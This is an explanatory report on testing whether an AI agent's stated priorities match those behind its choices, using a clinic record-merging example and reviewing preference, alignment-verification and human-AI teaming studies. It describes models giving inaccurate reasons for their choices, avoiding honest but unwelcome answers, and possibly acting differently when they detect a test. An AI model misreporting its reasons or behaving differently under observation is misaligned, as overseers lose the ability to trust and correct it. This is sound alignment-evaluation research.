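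Another problem is how these tests are worded. Ogg and colleagues usually asked the model to imagine being a named participant in a psychology experiment, and Kuric and colleagues asked it to represent a whole group of participants, so a good score shows that the model can predict what people would answer. For at least some models, the answers depend on whose view the model is asked for. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6's correlation with people's answers rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while GPT-5.4's barely changed.

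The manager could ask the agent to rate the concepts based on how it will treat them over the weekend. It might still answer as a typical clinic manager would, and its answers might not guide its choices. Most managers would say that deleting patient records requires approval, so an agent could give that answer without having learned anything about this clinic. Fewer would accept a late opening on Monday to avoid an unchecked merge. If the agent expects this manager to accept a late opening for that reason, it is more likely to have learned that from her.

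## Do the priorities an AI states match the ones behind its choices?

An agent could tell the manager that it would accept a late opening on Monday to avoid an unchecked merge, and then merge all 300 pairs on Saturday night. Ratings, sorts, maps and rankings are useful only if a respondent's answers reflect what guides its actions. To check this for priorities, researchers can compare those a respondent reports (stated priorities) with those they infer from its choices (revealed priorities). Priority rankings failed to predict how human teams coped with the simulated earthquake, which is a reason to doubt that such rankings reflect what guides actions.

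### Reading priorities from choices

To estimate revealed priorities, a researcher offers many pairs of options described by the same attributes. Each option is better in some respects and worse in others, so every choice gives something up. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for outcomes with two possible values, to find the weights that best account for the choices:

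ln[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's level on one attribute minus B's, and each b is the weight on that attribute. The constant b₀ measures any tendency to choose the option labelled A regardless of its attributes.

Suppose the clinic's agent has chosen one migration plan from each of several hundred pairs. Each plan is rated low (−1), medium (0) or high (1) on four attributes, and the fitted b₀ is zero. The table shows the fitted weights applied to a new pair.

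| Attribute | Plan A: wait for approval | Plan B: merge now | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of records | 1 | −1 | +2 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Opening on time | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Bookings kept running | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Low cost | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to −0.3, which makes p about 0.43, so the agent will probably merge now. The driver of a choice is the attribute that contributes most towards it, which here is opening on time.

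The weights also rank the agent's priorities. One step of punctuality counts for almost as much as two steps of record safety, so if the agent had told the manager that record safety came first, its choices would contradict that claim. Only the ratios between the weights reflect priorities, because choosing less consistently would make all the weights smaller. The ratios also depend on what the levels stand for. If "low" punctuality meant opening a week late instead of on Monday afternoon, the weight on punctuality would probably be larger.

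### The reason an AI gives

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the priorities models state with the ones behind their choices. They tested four families of small language models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. Each family was tested in two settings, one with more reasoning before the answer and one with little or none. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, each set at one of three levels. A drug's attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. In the same reply as its choice, the model named the attribute that was most important for that choice.

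For each model, setting and subject, the researchers fitted a logistic choice model to the answers on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones. They presented each problem in four versions, changing the order of the attributes and swapping the labels A and B, and repeated each version three times.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally predicted 69.2%, so the models favoured some attributes over others fairly consistently. But the attribute they named matched the one with the largest fitted weight only 61.0% of the time.

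A model that named one of the four attributes at random would match the driver 25% of the time. That baseline is too low, because a sensible reason has to be an advantage of the chosen option, and the chosen option often had only one or two. If all three levels were equally common, a model that picked one of those advantages at random would match the driver roughly half the time. In about a fifth of the choices, no sensible reason could match the driver, because the choice model predicted the wrong option and its driver was an advantage of the option the language model had turned down. The realistic range therefore runs from about 50% to about 80%, and 61% is only about a third of the way up.

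The match varied widely around the average. It was 37% for GPT-5-nano using minimal reasoning to choose software, and 85% for GPT-5-mini using more reasoning to choose policies. Extra reasoning improved the match in every subject for three of the four model families. With extra reasoning, Ministral's match got worse and its choices became harder to predict. The clinic's agent is probably more capable than any of these models and might report its reasons better, but the manager couldn't assume so without testing it.

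Freedman and Toni also asked the model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1. These answers were more repeatable than the first kind but matched the driver no better, at 61.3%. Giving the same ranking ten times out of ten therefore shows that an agent's answer is stable, but not that the agent acts on it.

### Is the fitted driver the real one?

Some of the mismatch could come from the choice model. As *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out, options usually differ in many ways at once, so it is often unclear which factor led to a choice. In the clinic example, if the weight on low cost were 1.0, punctuality would still be the driver, but an agent that named cost would hardly be misreporting. Freedman and Toni found the same problem in their data. In the quarter of cases where the two strongest attributes were closest in strength, the named attribute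 differed from the driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart.

The form of the equation matters less. Two other versions, one with interactions between attributes, gave the same driver as the original in 92% to 96% of cases.

A better test is to remove an attribute and see whether the choice changes. Freedman and Toni did this for three combinations of model and subject, and found 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59% of these cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36%, so the driver was evidently the better guide to what mattered. Some choices would have changed even with nothing removed, since across all the models two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. Ordinary variation may therefore account for much of the 36%.

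Researchers can also mismeasure an attribute. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026), 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated real answers. Their priorities matched their ratings when the study used other people's impressions to determine which AIs were strong on a quality, but not when it used a score computed from the text. If the clinic's test counted a plan as safe because it kept a backup, but the agent judged safety by whether a merge could be undone, the agent could look inconsistent when it isn't.

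The same gap appeared when two of the models chose between plans to protect a mid-sized hospital with a small IT team from cyberattacks. They compared the plans on six attributes, including speed of deployment and continuity of service. The choice model correctly predicted 85% and 89% of their choices, but the attributes they named matched the one driving the choice 64% and 56% of the time.

### Do preferred outcomes make an AI work harder?

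An AI's choices can be consistent with one another and still have little to do with how it behaves elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or the number of people from a given country saved from a terminal illness. They used these choices to fit a ranking of outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

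They then gave the models four writing tasks, including grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. They framed each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked high and another for one it ranked low. A panel of three AI judges picked the better entry without knowing which outcome each was written for.

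The entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When one of two otherwise identical prompts included a direct request for effort, the entry from that prompt won 76.8% of the time, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the one task where the researchers tried it.

This is weaker evidence about the clinic than it first appears, because the manager wants to know what the agent will sacrifice when two of her instructions conflict. Zhou and Ackerman instead attached outcomes to the work as rewards, such as a donation to a cause the agent likes. A principal might welcome an agent that works equally well whatever its employer does with the proceeds. The response to a direct request is also mildly encouraging, since the manager gives the agent her priorities as instructions.

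The experiment does show that a coherent ranking isn't enough. Even if the agent's choices between plans fit a single ranking almost perfectly, a manager would still need to check whether the agent followed that ranking when editing records.

### Choosing when the facts are uncertain

On Saturday night the agent won't know for certain whether two records belong to the same patient. Its choice will depend on both its priorities and how likely it thinks a match is, and a researcher has to separate the two.

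Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They asked four AI configurations how likely it was that a patient had a condition, and separately whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then calculated which relative weights for avoiding a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would best explain the decisions.

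The same method works for duplicates. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that two records match. It says that a wrong merge is 20 times as bad as leaving a duplicate in place, and that asking the manager costs half as much as a leftover duplicate. The expected costs are:

- merge: 0.1 × 20 = 2
- leave both records: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- ask: 0.5

The agent should ask, according to the priorities it states. But if its past decisions imply that it treats a wrong merge as only three times as bad, merging has an expected cost of 0.3, and it will merge. The confidence it needs before merging drops from 97.5% under the stated costs to about 83% under the costs implied by its decisions.

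Yamin and colleagues found gaps between the priorities AIs stated and the ones behind their choices. The costs the AIs reported accounted for 24% to 60% of their decisions, depending on the AI and on whether it was looking at a particular case. The costs inferred from their choices accounted for 61% to 82%, though these had an advantage because the researchers had chosen them to fit those same decisions. Still, some of the self-reports did worse than random guessing, which would be right one time in three because there were three options.

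The researchers also told the AIs how heavily to weigh each kind of error. The weights implied by the AIs' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. For GPT-5, the weights moved the wrong way in an eighth of the settings with high reasoning effort and a quarter with minimal effort. So if the manager wrote "treat a wrong merge as 20 times worse than a duplicate", she would still need to check how the agent applied that figure.

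Small changes to the question also affected the AIs' choices. Some AIs deferred almost every time but became more decisive when the researchers added a probability to the prompt. An agent that asks about every doubtful pair in Friday's test might ask much less on Saturday if its matching software shows "93% match" beside each one.

### Asking for the same priority twice

If an agent has a single set of priorities, it should give consistent answers to different questions about them. The manager could ask how many hours of delay are worth accepting to check every merge, and how many are worth accepting to keep bookings running. If the agent answers ten and four, then when asked to compare the two directly, it should say that checking every merge is worth six more hours of delay.

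Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran this kind of check on six AIs. They gave each AI a short description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. The AI estimated the most that person would pay for each item, and what price change would make two offers equally attractive. Depending on the AI, the two methods gave different values for 42% to 88% of the pairs, beyond what random variation would explain. For 2% to 12.5% of pairs, the methods ranked the two offers in opposite order.

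Many of the differences were small. For flights and apartments, the error left after fitting the best single set of values averaged 2% to 6% of the price, though for hotels it was 19% to 45%. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people are also inconsistent about what they would pay. But the AIs were estimating someone else's preferences from a description, which is what the clinic's agent has to do. The manager should worry more if the agent's preference reverses when she changes the question than if its answer is seven hours instead of six.

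AIs choose between tasks more consistently. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 language models picked one of two tasks and then had to start on it. The more capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring task A to B, B to C and C to A. However, several models strongly favoured whichever task was listed first, or whichever was listed second, which is another reason to present each pair in both orders.

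Wang and colleagues found some influences on models' choices that a list of task concepts wouldn't include. The models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Wang and colleagues estimate that the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time.

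The researchers had invited the models to choose, and an agent with an assigned task might do the dull parts anyway. But comparing 300 pairs of records line by line is tedious. If tedium affects how thoroughly the agent checks them, neither ranking the eight concepts nor choosing between plans that leave tedium out will reveal it.

### Priorities that come from instructions

Most of these experiments measured preferences the models already had, but the manager wants to know whether an agent will act on hers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers gave three language models written descriptions of what to value, covering 24 combinations of their own earnings, a partner's earnings, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which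 these aims conflicted, and the researchers used their moves to estimate how much weight they gave each aim.

The instructions clearly had an effect. Intended and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. The estimates reflected extreme priorities best and tended not to distinguish between moderate ones. When the instructions gave earnings a third of the total weight, the average estimate was 0.47, and when they gave earnings half, it was 0.48.

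The same instruction also sometimes had different effects in different games. Models told to care only about the environment gave it nearly all the weight in one game, but an average weight of 0.42 in another. In the second game, players shared a limited resource. Restraint in such a game can serve both the environment and the player's own earnings, so the models' choices may have been weaker evidence of which motive was behind them.

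If this carries over to the clinic, the agent's choices should reliably reflect "never merge without approval, even if we open late." They might not reliably reflect "records matter somewhat more than the deadline," so the manager would do better to turn that into a rule about particular cases.

Without any instructions, the models looked more generous in standard preference tests than in the games. In the tests, they seemed to value a partner's earnings about as much as their own, but their moves in the games gave those earnings almost no weight. Both sets of estimates came from choices, so replacing a questionnaire with simple choices doesn't guarantee a better forecast of behaviour in a more complicated situation.

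### The case for asking

Stated priorities do contain information. In two versions of the drug problem, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute as decisive in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. They almost always cited a relevant attribute, even when it wasn't the one that decided their choice.

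Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 imaginary characters, each with random weights on five attributes. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from common sense. One character might prefer small flats with low ceilings, for example. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. When asked in separate conversations how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

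Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. For preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, it raised the correlations from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.70. Developers might therefore be able to make an agent's stated priorities more trustworthy, although nobody has shown that this works for priorities within a long task.

People aren't a perfect standard either. In research on people's reports of their own weights, the best correlation Plunkett and colleagues found was about 0.80, and other studies found people less accurate. People also have trouble putting their priorities into instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. An AI that saw 13 of their earlier choices predicted 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for an AI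 that saw only their instructions. Seeing just two earlier choices was enough to predict as well as the instructions did. When people had to pick which AI should act for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

This is another reason to give the agent examples of the manager's past decisions as well as her list of priorities. She should also make the test choices herself. If she puts the deadline above record safety when she does, a mismatch between her stated ranking and the agent's choices may be due to a fault in her instructions.

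### What a stated ranking is worth

An AI's stated ranking is better evidence of how it will act when the ranking is wrong than when it is right. Suppose half of all agents would put record safety first when they act. Of those, 95% say so, but so do 60% of the others, because it is the answer anyone would expect. An agent that says record safety comes first then has a 61% chance of acting that way, up from 50%, while one that says something else comes first has only an 11% chance. These figures are invented, but wrong answers will be more informative than right ones wherever the right answer is easy to guess.

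The manager should ask the agent to rank its priorities, because it takes a minute and, if the answer is bad, she knows to stop and rewrite the instructions. A good answer should make her only slightly more confident. She would learn more from the agent's choices between concrete plans, especially if she makes approval and the deadline conflict and picks the decisions that best distinguish her priorities from others. The agent might still choose differently in real work, so the closer the test comes to it, with copies of real records and a deadline the agent has to meet, the less she has to assume about whether its priorities will carry over.

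## Can a short set of test decisions show that an AI's goals match a person's?

If the clinic's manager tests the agent with choices between concrete plans, she has to decide which choices to include. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for the shortest set that would be enough, and compared it to a driver's test. An examiner only needs to find out whether a driver is fit for the road, not everything the driver knows. Similarly, the tester only checks whether an AI's values would lead it to do what the person wants, without trying to work out exactly what those values are.

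### One record against three hours

Suppose the manager cares about only two things, lost records and time. The records are routine and her staff could re-enter them from paper, so she gives a lost record a weight of 3 and an hour saved a weight of 1. She would give up a record to save four hours, but not to save two.

She asks the AI whether it would lose one record to save two hours. She gives a lost record a weight of 3 and a saved hour a weight of 1, so the trade scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the AI should refuse. An AI that gives both a weight of 1 scores the trade at +1 and accepts, so the test detects the mismatch. But an AI that gives a record a weight of 2.5 and an hour a weight of 1 scores it at −0.5, so it refuses and passes the test. If she raises the saving to 2.8 hours, she would still refuse, at −0.2, but this AI would accept, at +0.3.

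| Weights (record, hour) | Lose one record to save 2 hours | To save 2.8 hours | To save 3.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: 3, 1 | refuse | refuse | accept |
| AI: 1, 1 | accept (wrong) | accept (wrong) | accept |
| AI: 2.5, 1 | refuse | accept (wrong) | accept |
| AI: 10, 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse (wrong) |
| AI: 6, 2 | refuse | refuse | accept |

The manager is indifferent at a delay of exactly three hours, and questions closer to that point can reveal smaller differences between her weights and the AI's. She needs a question on each side of it. If she asked only about delays of 2 and 2.8 hours, she would miss the AI with weights of 10 and 1, which would delay the migration for nine hours to keep one routine record. The AI with weights of 6 and 2 passes every test, as it should, because doubling every weight changes no choice.

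### Ruling out half the possibilities at a time

Brown and colleagues score each situation with a reward, which is a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ measures one feature of the situation s, such as the number of records lost, and each w is the weight on that feature. A plan's score is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counted for less. If the manager prefers plan A to plan B, then multiplying each of her weights by A's total for that feature minus B's, and adding up the results, must give a number greater than zero.

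That inequality rules out half of all possible weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) explains that only the direction of the weights matters, so with two features we can picture every possible AI as a direction on a circle. Each preference corresponds to a line through the centre and rules out every direction on one side of it. The question about 2.8 hours leaves 180 of the 360 degrees, and the one about 3.2 hours narrows that to a wedge of just over 2 degrees. With three features, the circle becomes a sphere, and each preference corresponds to a plane that cuts it in half.

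The remaining region doesn't always have to be that small. Brown and colleagues count an AI as aligned if everything it would do is best by the person's weights, even if its weights are different. If the only trades available that weekend saved either two hours or five hours per record, the AI with weights of 2.5 and 1 would choose as the manager would, so failing it would be a mistake. Brown and colleagues therefore derive the questions from the environment, comparing the best action in each situation with each worse one. The weights that rank the best action higher in every comparison form a region with flat sides, the *aligned reward polytope*. The region excludes its edges, because an AI with weights on an edge is indifferent between a best action and a worse one and might take either.

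Many of these comparisons are redundant. Any AI that answers correctly about 2.8 and 3.2 hours will also answer correctly about two hours, so the manager can drop the two-hour question. To find redundant comparisons, Brown and colleagues take one at a time and use linear programming to look for weights that violate it but satisfy all the others. If no such weights exist, they delete the comparison.

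Checking for a match also takes fewer questions than measuring the AI's weights. Suppose an AI could value a record at anywhere from 0 to 100 hours. Finding the value to the nearest tenth of an hour takes about ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities, but checking that it lies between 2.8 and 3.2 hours takes two. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that the number of comparisons needed to learn a full set of weights grows at least in proportion to the number of features, and also grows with the precision required. Checking for a match takes more questions with more features too, but not with more precision. If the manager had a weight for each of the eight task concepts, she could check seven of them against the eighth with 14 questions, two for each.

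### What each test requires

The exact test assumes that the AI and the person use the same features and that the AI is rational, meaning it always chooses what scores highest by its own weights. Brown and colleagues prove that the tester can then verify alignment by asking for the AI's weights, its rewards in a sample of situations, the total reward it expects from given situations and actions, or its preferences between plans. Only the preferences are much use with a language model, because its stated priorities are a poor guide to its choices.

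If the tester can only observe actions and can't assume the AI is rational, no finite number of questions is enough for an exact test, because an agent that acts partly at random could get every answer right by luck. For example, an agent that asks before merging a pair of records 99% of the time has an 82% chance of passing a test that repeats this decision 20 times. Over 300 pairs, it would have a 95% chance of merging at least one without asking.

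Brown and colleagues propose three approximate tests for this case, which differ in where they check the AI's actions:

- in situations where the best action is far better than the average one
- along routes chosen to reveal as much as possible about the person's weights
- in the situations behind the comparisons that remain after removing redundant ones.

A tester can also build the test for a person who can't put numbers on their values. The tester asks the person to choose between many pairs of plans, treats each answer as an inequality, and drops the questions whose inequalities are redundant. The AI must then give the same answers as the person to the remaining questions.

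### Two questions for any number of environments

A test based on one weekend's trades might not apply to the next job. But Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can be enough to test an AI in an unlimited number of environments, provided the possible situations and the person's rewards for them stay the same.

Suppose the manager scores the worst possible result at 0, the best at 1, and opening at noon on Monday with every record intact at 0.7. In the first test environment, the AI can keep the noon opening or take a gamble with a 65% chance of the best result and a 35% chance of the worst. She would keep the noon opening. In the second environment, the chance of the best result is 75%, and she would gamble. A rational AI that agrees with her both times must score the noon opening between 0.65 and 0.75. Each environment offers a gamble like this for every possible result, so an AI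 that passes scores every result within 0.05 of her score. In any later task, its choices would lower her total score by at most a tenth of what she would get if every step scored 1.

The proof holds even if the reward isn't a weighted sum, but its other conditions are hard to meet. The tester must be able to build any environment, and must know every possible result and how much the person values it. Also, a single query includes all the agent's choices in an environment, so with 1,000 results between the best and the worst, the "two queries" would contain 2,000 choices.

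### Gridworlds and a simulated car

Brown and colleagues tried the tests on gridworlds, simple maps made of squares. In one, an agent has to cross an island to a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two questions were enough to verify any rational agent. One checked that the agent preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and the other that it preferred ordinary squares to water.

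They then generated random maps and agents with random weights. The exact tests made no errors, as the theory guarantees for agents that are rational by design. The approximate tests never failed an aligned agent, but they passed some misaligned ones. Checking actions along revealing routes was nearly perfect. Checking only the situations behind the remaining comparisons took fewer questions but passed more misaligned agents. Looking for situations where the best action was far better than average took the most questions, and the number grew with the size of the map even when the goals were no more complicated.

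In the second set of experiments, each question was a choice between two paths for a simulated car. With a simulated person supplying the preferences, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one used only 6 of the 100 questions that the simulated person had answered. However, an AI counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a pool of questions drawn from more than 1,000 of the same kind. The result shows that six well-chosen questions can replace a much larger set, but it does not show that the car would drive well.

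In a small pilot, Brown and colleagues supplied the preferences themselves, and accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned AIs, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Some of the errors may have come from the labels, because the researchers labeled each AI as aligned or misaligned by judging whether its best path seemed reasonable.

A six-question test also saves more of the AI's time than the person's. The clinic's manager might still have to answer 50 or 100 questions to produce the test, while an agent can easily answer thousands. A short test is most useful when each question takes a lot of work to set up, such as a full rehearsal with copied records.

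### How close to indifference?

Questions near the manager's point of indifference detect the smallest differences, but some differences are too small to matter. An AI with weights of 2.5 and 1 will lose a record to save anything over 2.5 hours, so its worst mistake loses her the equivalent of half an hour. The worst mistake of the AI with equal weights loses her nearly two hours. If she can tolerate a loss of half an hour per record, she should ask about 2.5 and 3.5 hours, because AIs whose mistakes she would accept could fail on closer questions.

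The person may also be unsure of her own answer when the choice is close. Brown and colleagues dropped questions on which the person seemed nearly indifferent. In their pilot, dropping more of these questions made the test more accurate at first, because fewer aligned AIs failed, but dropping too many made it less accurate, because misaligned AIs began to pass.

Tests of ability use a similar principle. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) gives a formula in which a question provides the most information when the model has an even chance of getting it right. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) chose questions this way in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* and got nearly the same estimate of a model's ability from 41 questions as from all 5,600 in one benchmark. But such methods require knowing in advance how difficult each question is, and nobody knows this for decisions at this clinic.

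Questions chosen to separate known AIs may also work less well on a new one. In *Forty Questions* (2026), ten selected questions correctly identified the language model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. But when the researchers selected questions separately on each half of the data, only four of the first ten were the same.

For some decisions the manager has no point of indifference. If she would never delete a patient's only allergy record, however much time it saved, the best test is to ask about the largest time saving the agent could encounter, such as whether it would delete the record to save the entire weekend. A rational agent that refuses to delete the record to save 48 hours will also refuse when deleting it would save only two.

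### Inferring a mismatch from actions

A researcher can also watch people or agents at work and infer how they understand the task. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, did this with simulated surgical teams. They start with a probability for each mental model a team member might have, then update it after each action:

P(model | actions) ∝ P(model) × P(action 1 | model) × P(action 2 | model) × …

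Suppose the clinic's agent is equally likely to have a model of the task in which logging must come first or one in which the log is a report to write at the end. During a rehearsal, it compares duplicates before turning on the log, which has a probability of 0.1 under the first model and 0.6 under the second. Then it opens the merge tool without messaging anyone, which has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 under the same two models. Before the agent has merged anything, the manager can calculate that the odds are 6 × 2, or 12 to 1, that it is treating the log as a final report.

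Seo and colleagues applied the method to each team member and reported a mismatch when the members' most probable models differed. In one scenario, a surgeon asks a trainee anaesthetist for protamine, a drug that reverses a blood thinner. It has to be given gradually, but the trainee may think it should be given all at once. The trainee had the wrong model in 155 of 300 simulated operations, and the method detected 119 of these (77%) by the time the surgeon asked for the drug.

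Its overall accuracy was only 66.3%, which implies that it also wrongly reported a mismatch in about 65 of the 145 operations where the models matched. In a second scenario, about fetching surgical tools, it detected 75.9% of mismatches partway through the sequence and 98.5% by the end.

These are close to best-case results, because Seo and colleagues gave the method the same action probabilities that generated the simulated data. Nobody has such probabilities for a new AI agent. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) later learned them from 40 people who each worked with a robot teammate on two computer tasks, moving boxes and rescuing flood victims. It then inferred what each teammate intended to do next and interrupted with a suggestion when their plans seemed likely to clash.

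In a trial with 60 new participants, those who had this coach scored 90.8 on moving boxes, compared with 78.6 for those without it, and rescued 6.1 of the seven flood victims, compared with 5.3. But the coach could see the whole scene, while the participants saw only part of it, and it told them the best plan. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from good advice, whether or not the coach had correctly detected a mismatch.

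Conversation is another source of evidence. *Are you with me?* (2026) classifies mismatches using what teammates say and do, and notes that someone who misses an update will keep acting on an outdated understanding of the task. Messages and logs from an agent working overnight could provide similar evidence.

### Do language models fit the assumptions?

The first assumption is that the tester knows which features matter. Questions about lost records and hours, for example, can't reveal an aversion to tedious work.

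In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used a language model's numerical representation of text, so they didn't have to list the features. They compared models' replies before and after training to make them less toxic or more helpful, and inferred a range of reward weights that could explain the difference. The range narrowed over five rounds of evidence. For helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's reply about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

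This is evidence that a weighted sum can capture part of what a language model has learned to favour, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters. But a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate, since such estimates usually narrow with more data even if the true reward isn't a weighted sum. The features also have no readable names, so the manager couldn't look up the weight on a lost record.

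The tests also assume that the AI's reward stays the same from the test to the job. But language models' preferences can change with the wording of a question, and their behaviour with the surrounding software. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the same procedure for verifying answers greatly improved one model's support for verification and made no difference to another's. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that no finite set of observed behaviour can single out an AI's goals if the AI acts differently when it sees signs of a test.

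The assumption that the AI chooses near-rationally is more doubtful. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, find a key and unlock a door in a gridworld. They fitted a reward function to some of its moves and used that to predict others. The predictions were right 29.2% of the time when the model moved without reasoning and 45.2% when it reasoned first, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

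The same method recovered the pattern much better from a perfect planner's moves, so inconsistent choices are probably part of the explanation, though the fitted reward may also have been too simple. Larger models may be more consistent, and Freedman and Toni found that even small ones are more predictable when they choose between two described options.

An AI that chooses inconsistently needs a much longer test. Suppose the odds that it accepts a trade are e^(h − r), where h is the hours saved and r is the number of hours a record is worth under its weights. Offered 2.8 hours, an AI that shares the manager's weights would accept 45% of the time, and one with weights of 2.5 for a record and 1 for an hour would accept 57% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take around 170 repeats, whereas one answer would be enough if both were rational agents.

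The last assumption is that the principal can say what she prefers. Choosing between two plans is easier than assigning weights, but the manager may never have considered how many hours a record is worth. As with the similarity ratings, she could answer each question twice and test the agent only on the questions she answered the same way both times.

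## What have studies of teams of people and AI found about shared understanding?

Researchers have studied how people and AI systems work together in teams, but they have seldom compared the person's understanding of the task with the AI's. In some experiments the designers built the AI's understanding in, and in others the people on the team judged how well the AI understood, so neither kind of experiment tested the AI itself.

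### Who has to match whom

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* proposes how one person and one AI come to share a mental model. Each has a model of the task and a model of the other. The designer, the teammate, prior knowledge and experience of the task shape these models. As the two work together, their models converge. The shared model is the part that leads both to make the same predictions. In a larger team, the same analysis applies to every pair.

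The account includes the designer because designers influence an AI far more than they influence a person. The manager writes the agent's instructions, but the company that built it may have decided how often it reads incoming messages. When an AI's behaviour is fixed like this, only one set of expectations is correct, and the person has to adopt it. For example, if the agent checks for replies after every 50 pairs of records, a manager who texts "stop" and expects it to stop at once has the wrong mental model.

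Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* give an example of such a mistake, in which a user believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in a .gitignore file, which tells version-control software what to leave out. The user may then send sensitive data to an outside company without realising it. So the agent has to share the manager's priorities, but the manager also has to understand how the agent operates, and testing the agent doesn't check that.

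The 2022 review's advice on measuring the AI's side is out of date. It held that an AI could not easily fill in a rating scale or take part in an interview, and favoured direct questions about the state of the task and the team. Language models can now do all three, but it is difficult to tell whether their answers reflect what guides their actions. The review also noted that no study had yet measured both the human and the AI members of a team. The later experiments described below don't elicit a task model from both sides either.

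### Models built in, and models judged by the person

Some of the early experiments used "shared mental model" to mean a piece of software. Scheutz and colleagues designed a system in 2017 that would let robots keep track of goals, roles and a human teammate's state. In 2020, Gervits and colleagues built a version of it and tested it with people in a simulated task. They reported a benefit, but *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that the robots shared their knowledge only with one another. Gervits and colleagues compared robots with and without the software but never elicited the human's model, so they couldn't tell whether the person and the robots understood the task alike.

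Hanna and Richards (2018) instead asked people working with virtual characters to rate how much understanding they shared with the character. Higher ratings were associated with more trust in the character and better team performance. Like the questionnaires for human teams, these ratings record whether people felt understood.

In other experiments the AI teammate is really a person. *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* (Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023), a review of 110 articles, describes this "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a trained member of the research team secretly plays the AI. It is an easy way to find out how people would treat a teammate with abilities that nobody has built yet. But any mental model behind that teammate's behaviour is a human one, so the method can't show how an AI understands a task.

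### Varying what the person and the AI know

Sarah Walsh's doctoral research at Georgia Tech came closer to testing the effect of a shared model, because it separately varied people's models of the task and of the AI. Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, describe an experiment in which people made decisions with an AI's support. Each participant's model of the task was either complete or incomplete, and their model of the AI was either accurate or inaccurate. A quiz after the instructions checked that participants had the intended models.

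The researchers built the AI's side in. One version of the AI tried to maximise the team's score and the other tried to maximise its own, and they counted the first as having an accurate model of the team. There were five groups:

| Group | User's task model complete? | User's model of the AI accurate? | AI maximises the team's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shared model | yes | yes | yes |
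| Two-way team model | no | yes | yes |
| User models the AI only | no | yes | no |
| AI models the user only | no | no | yes |
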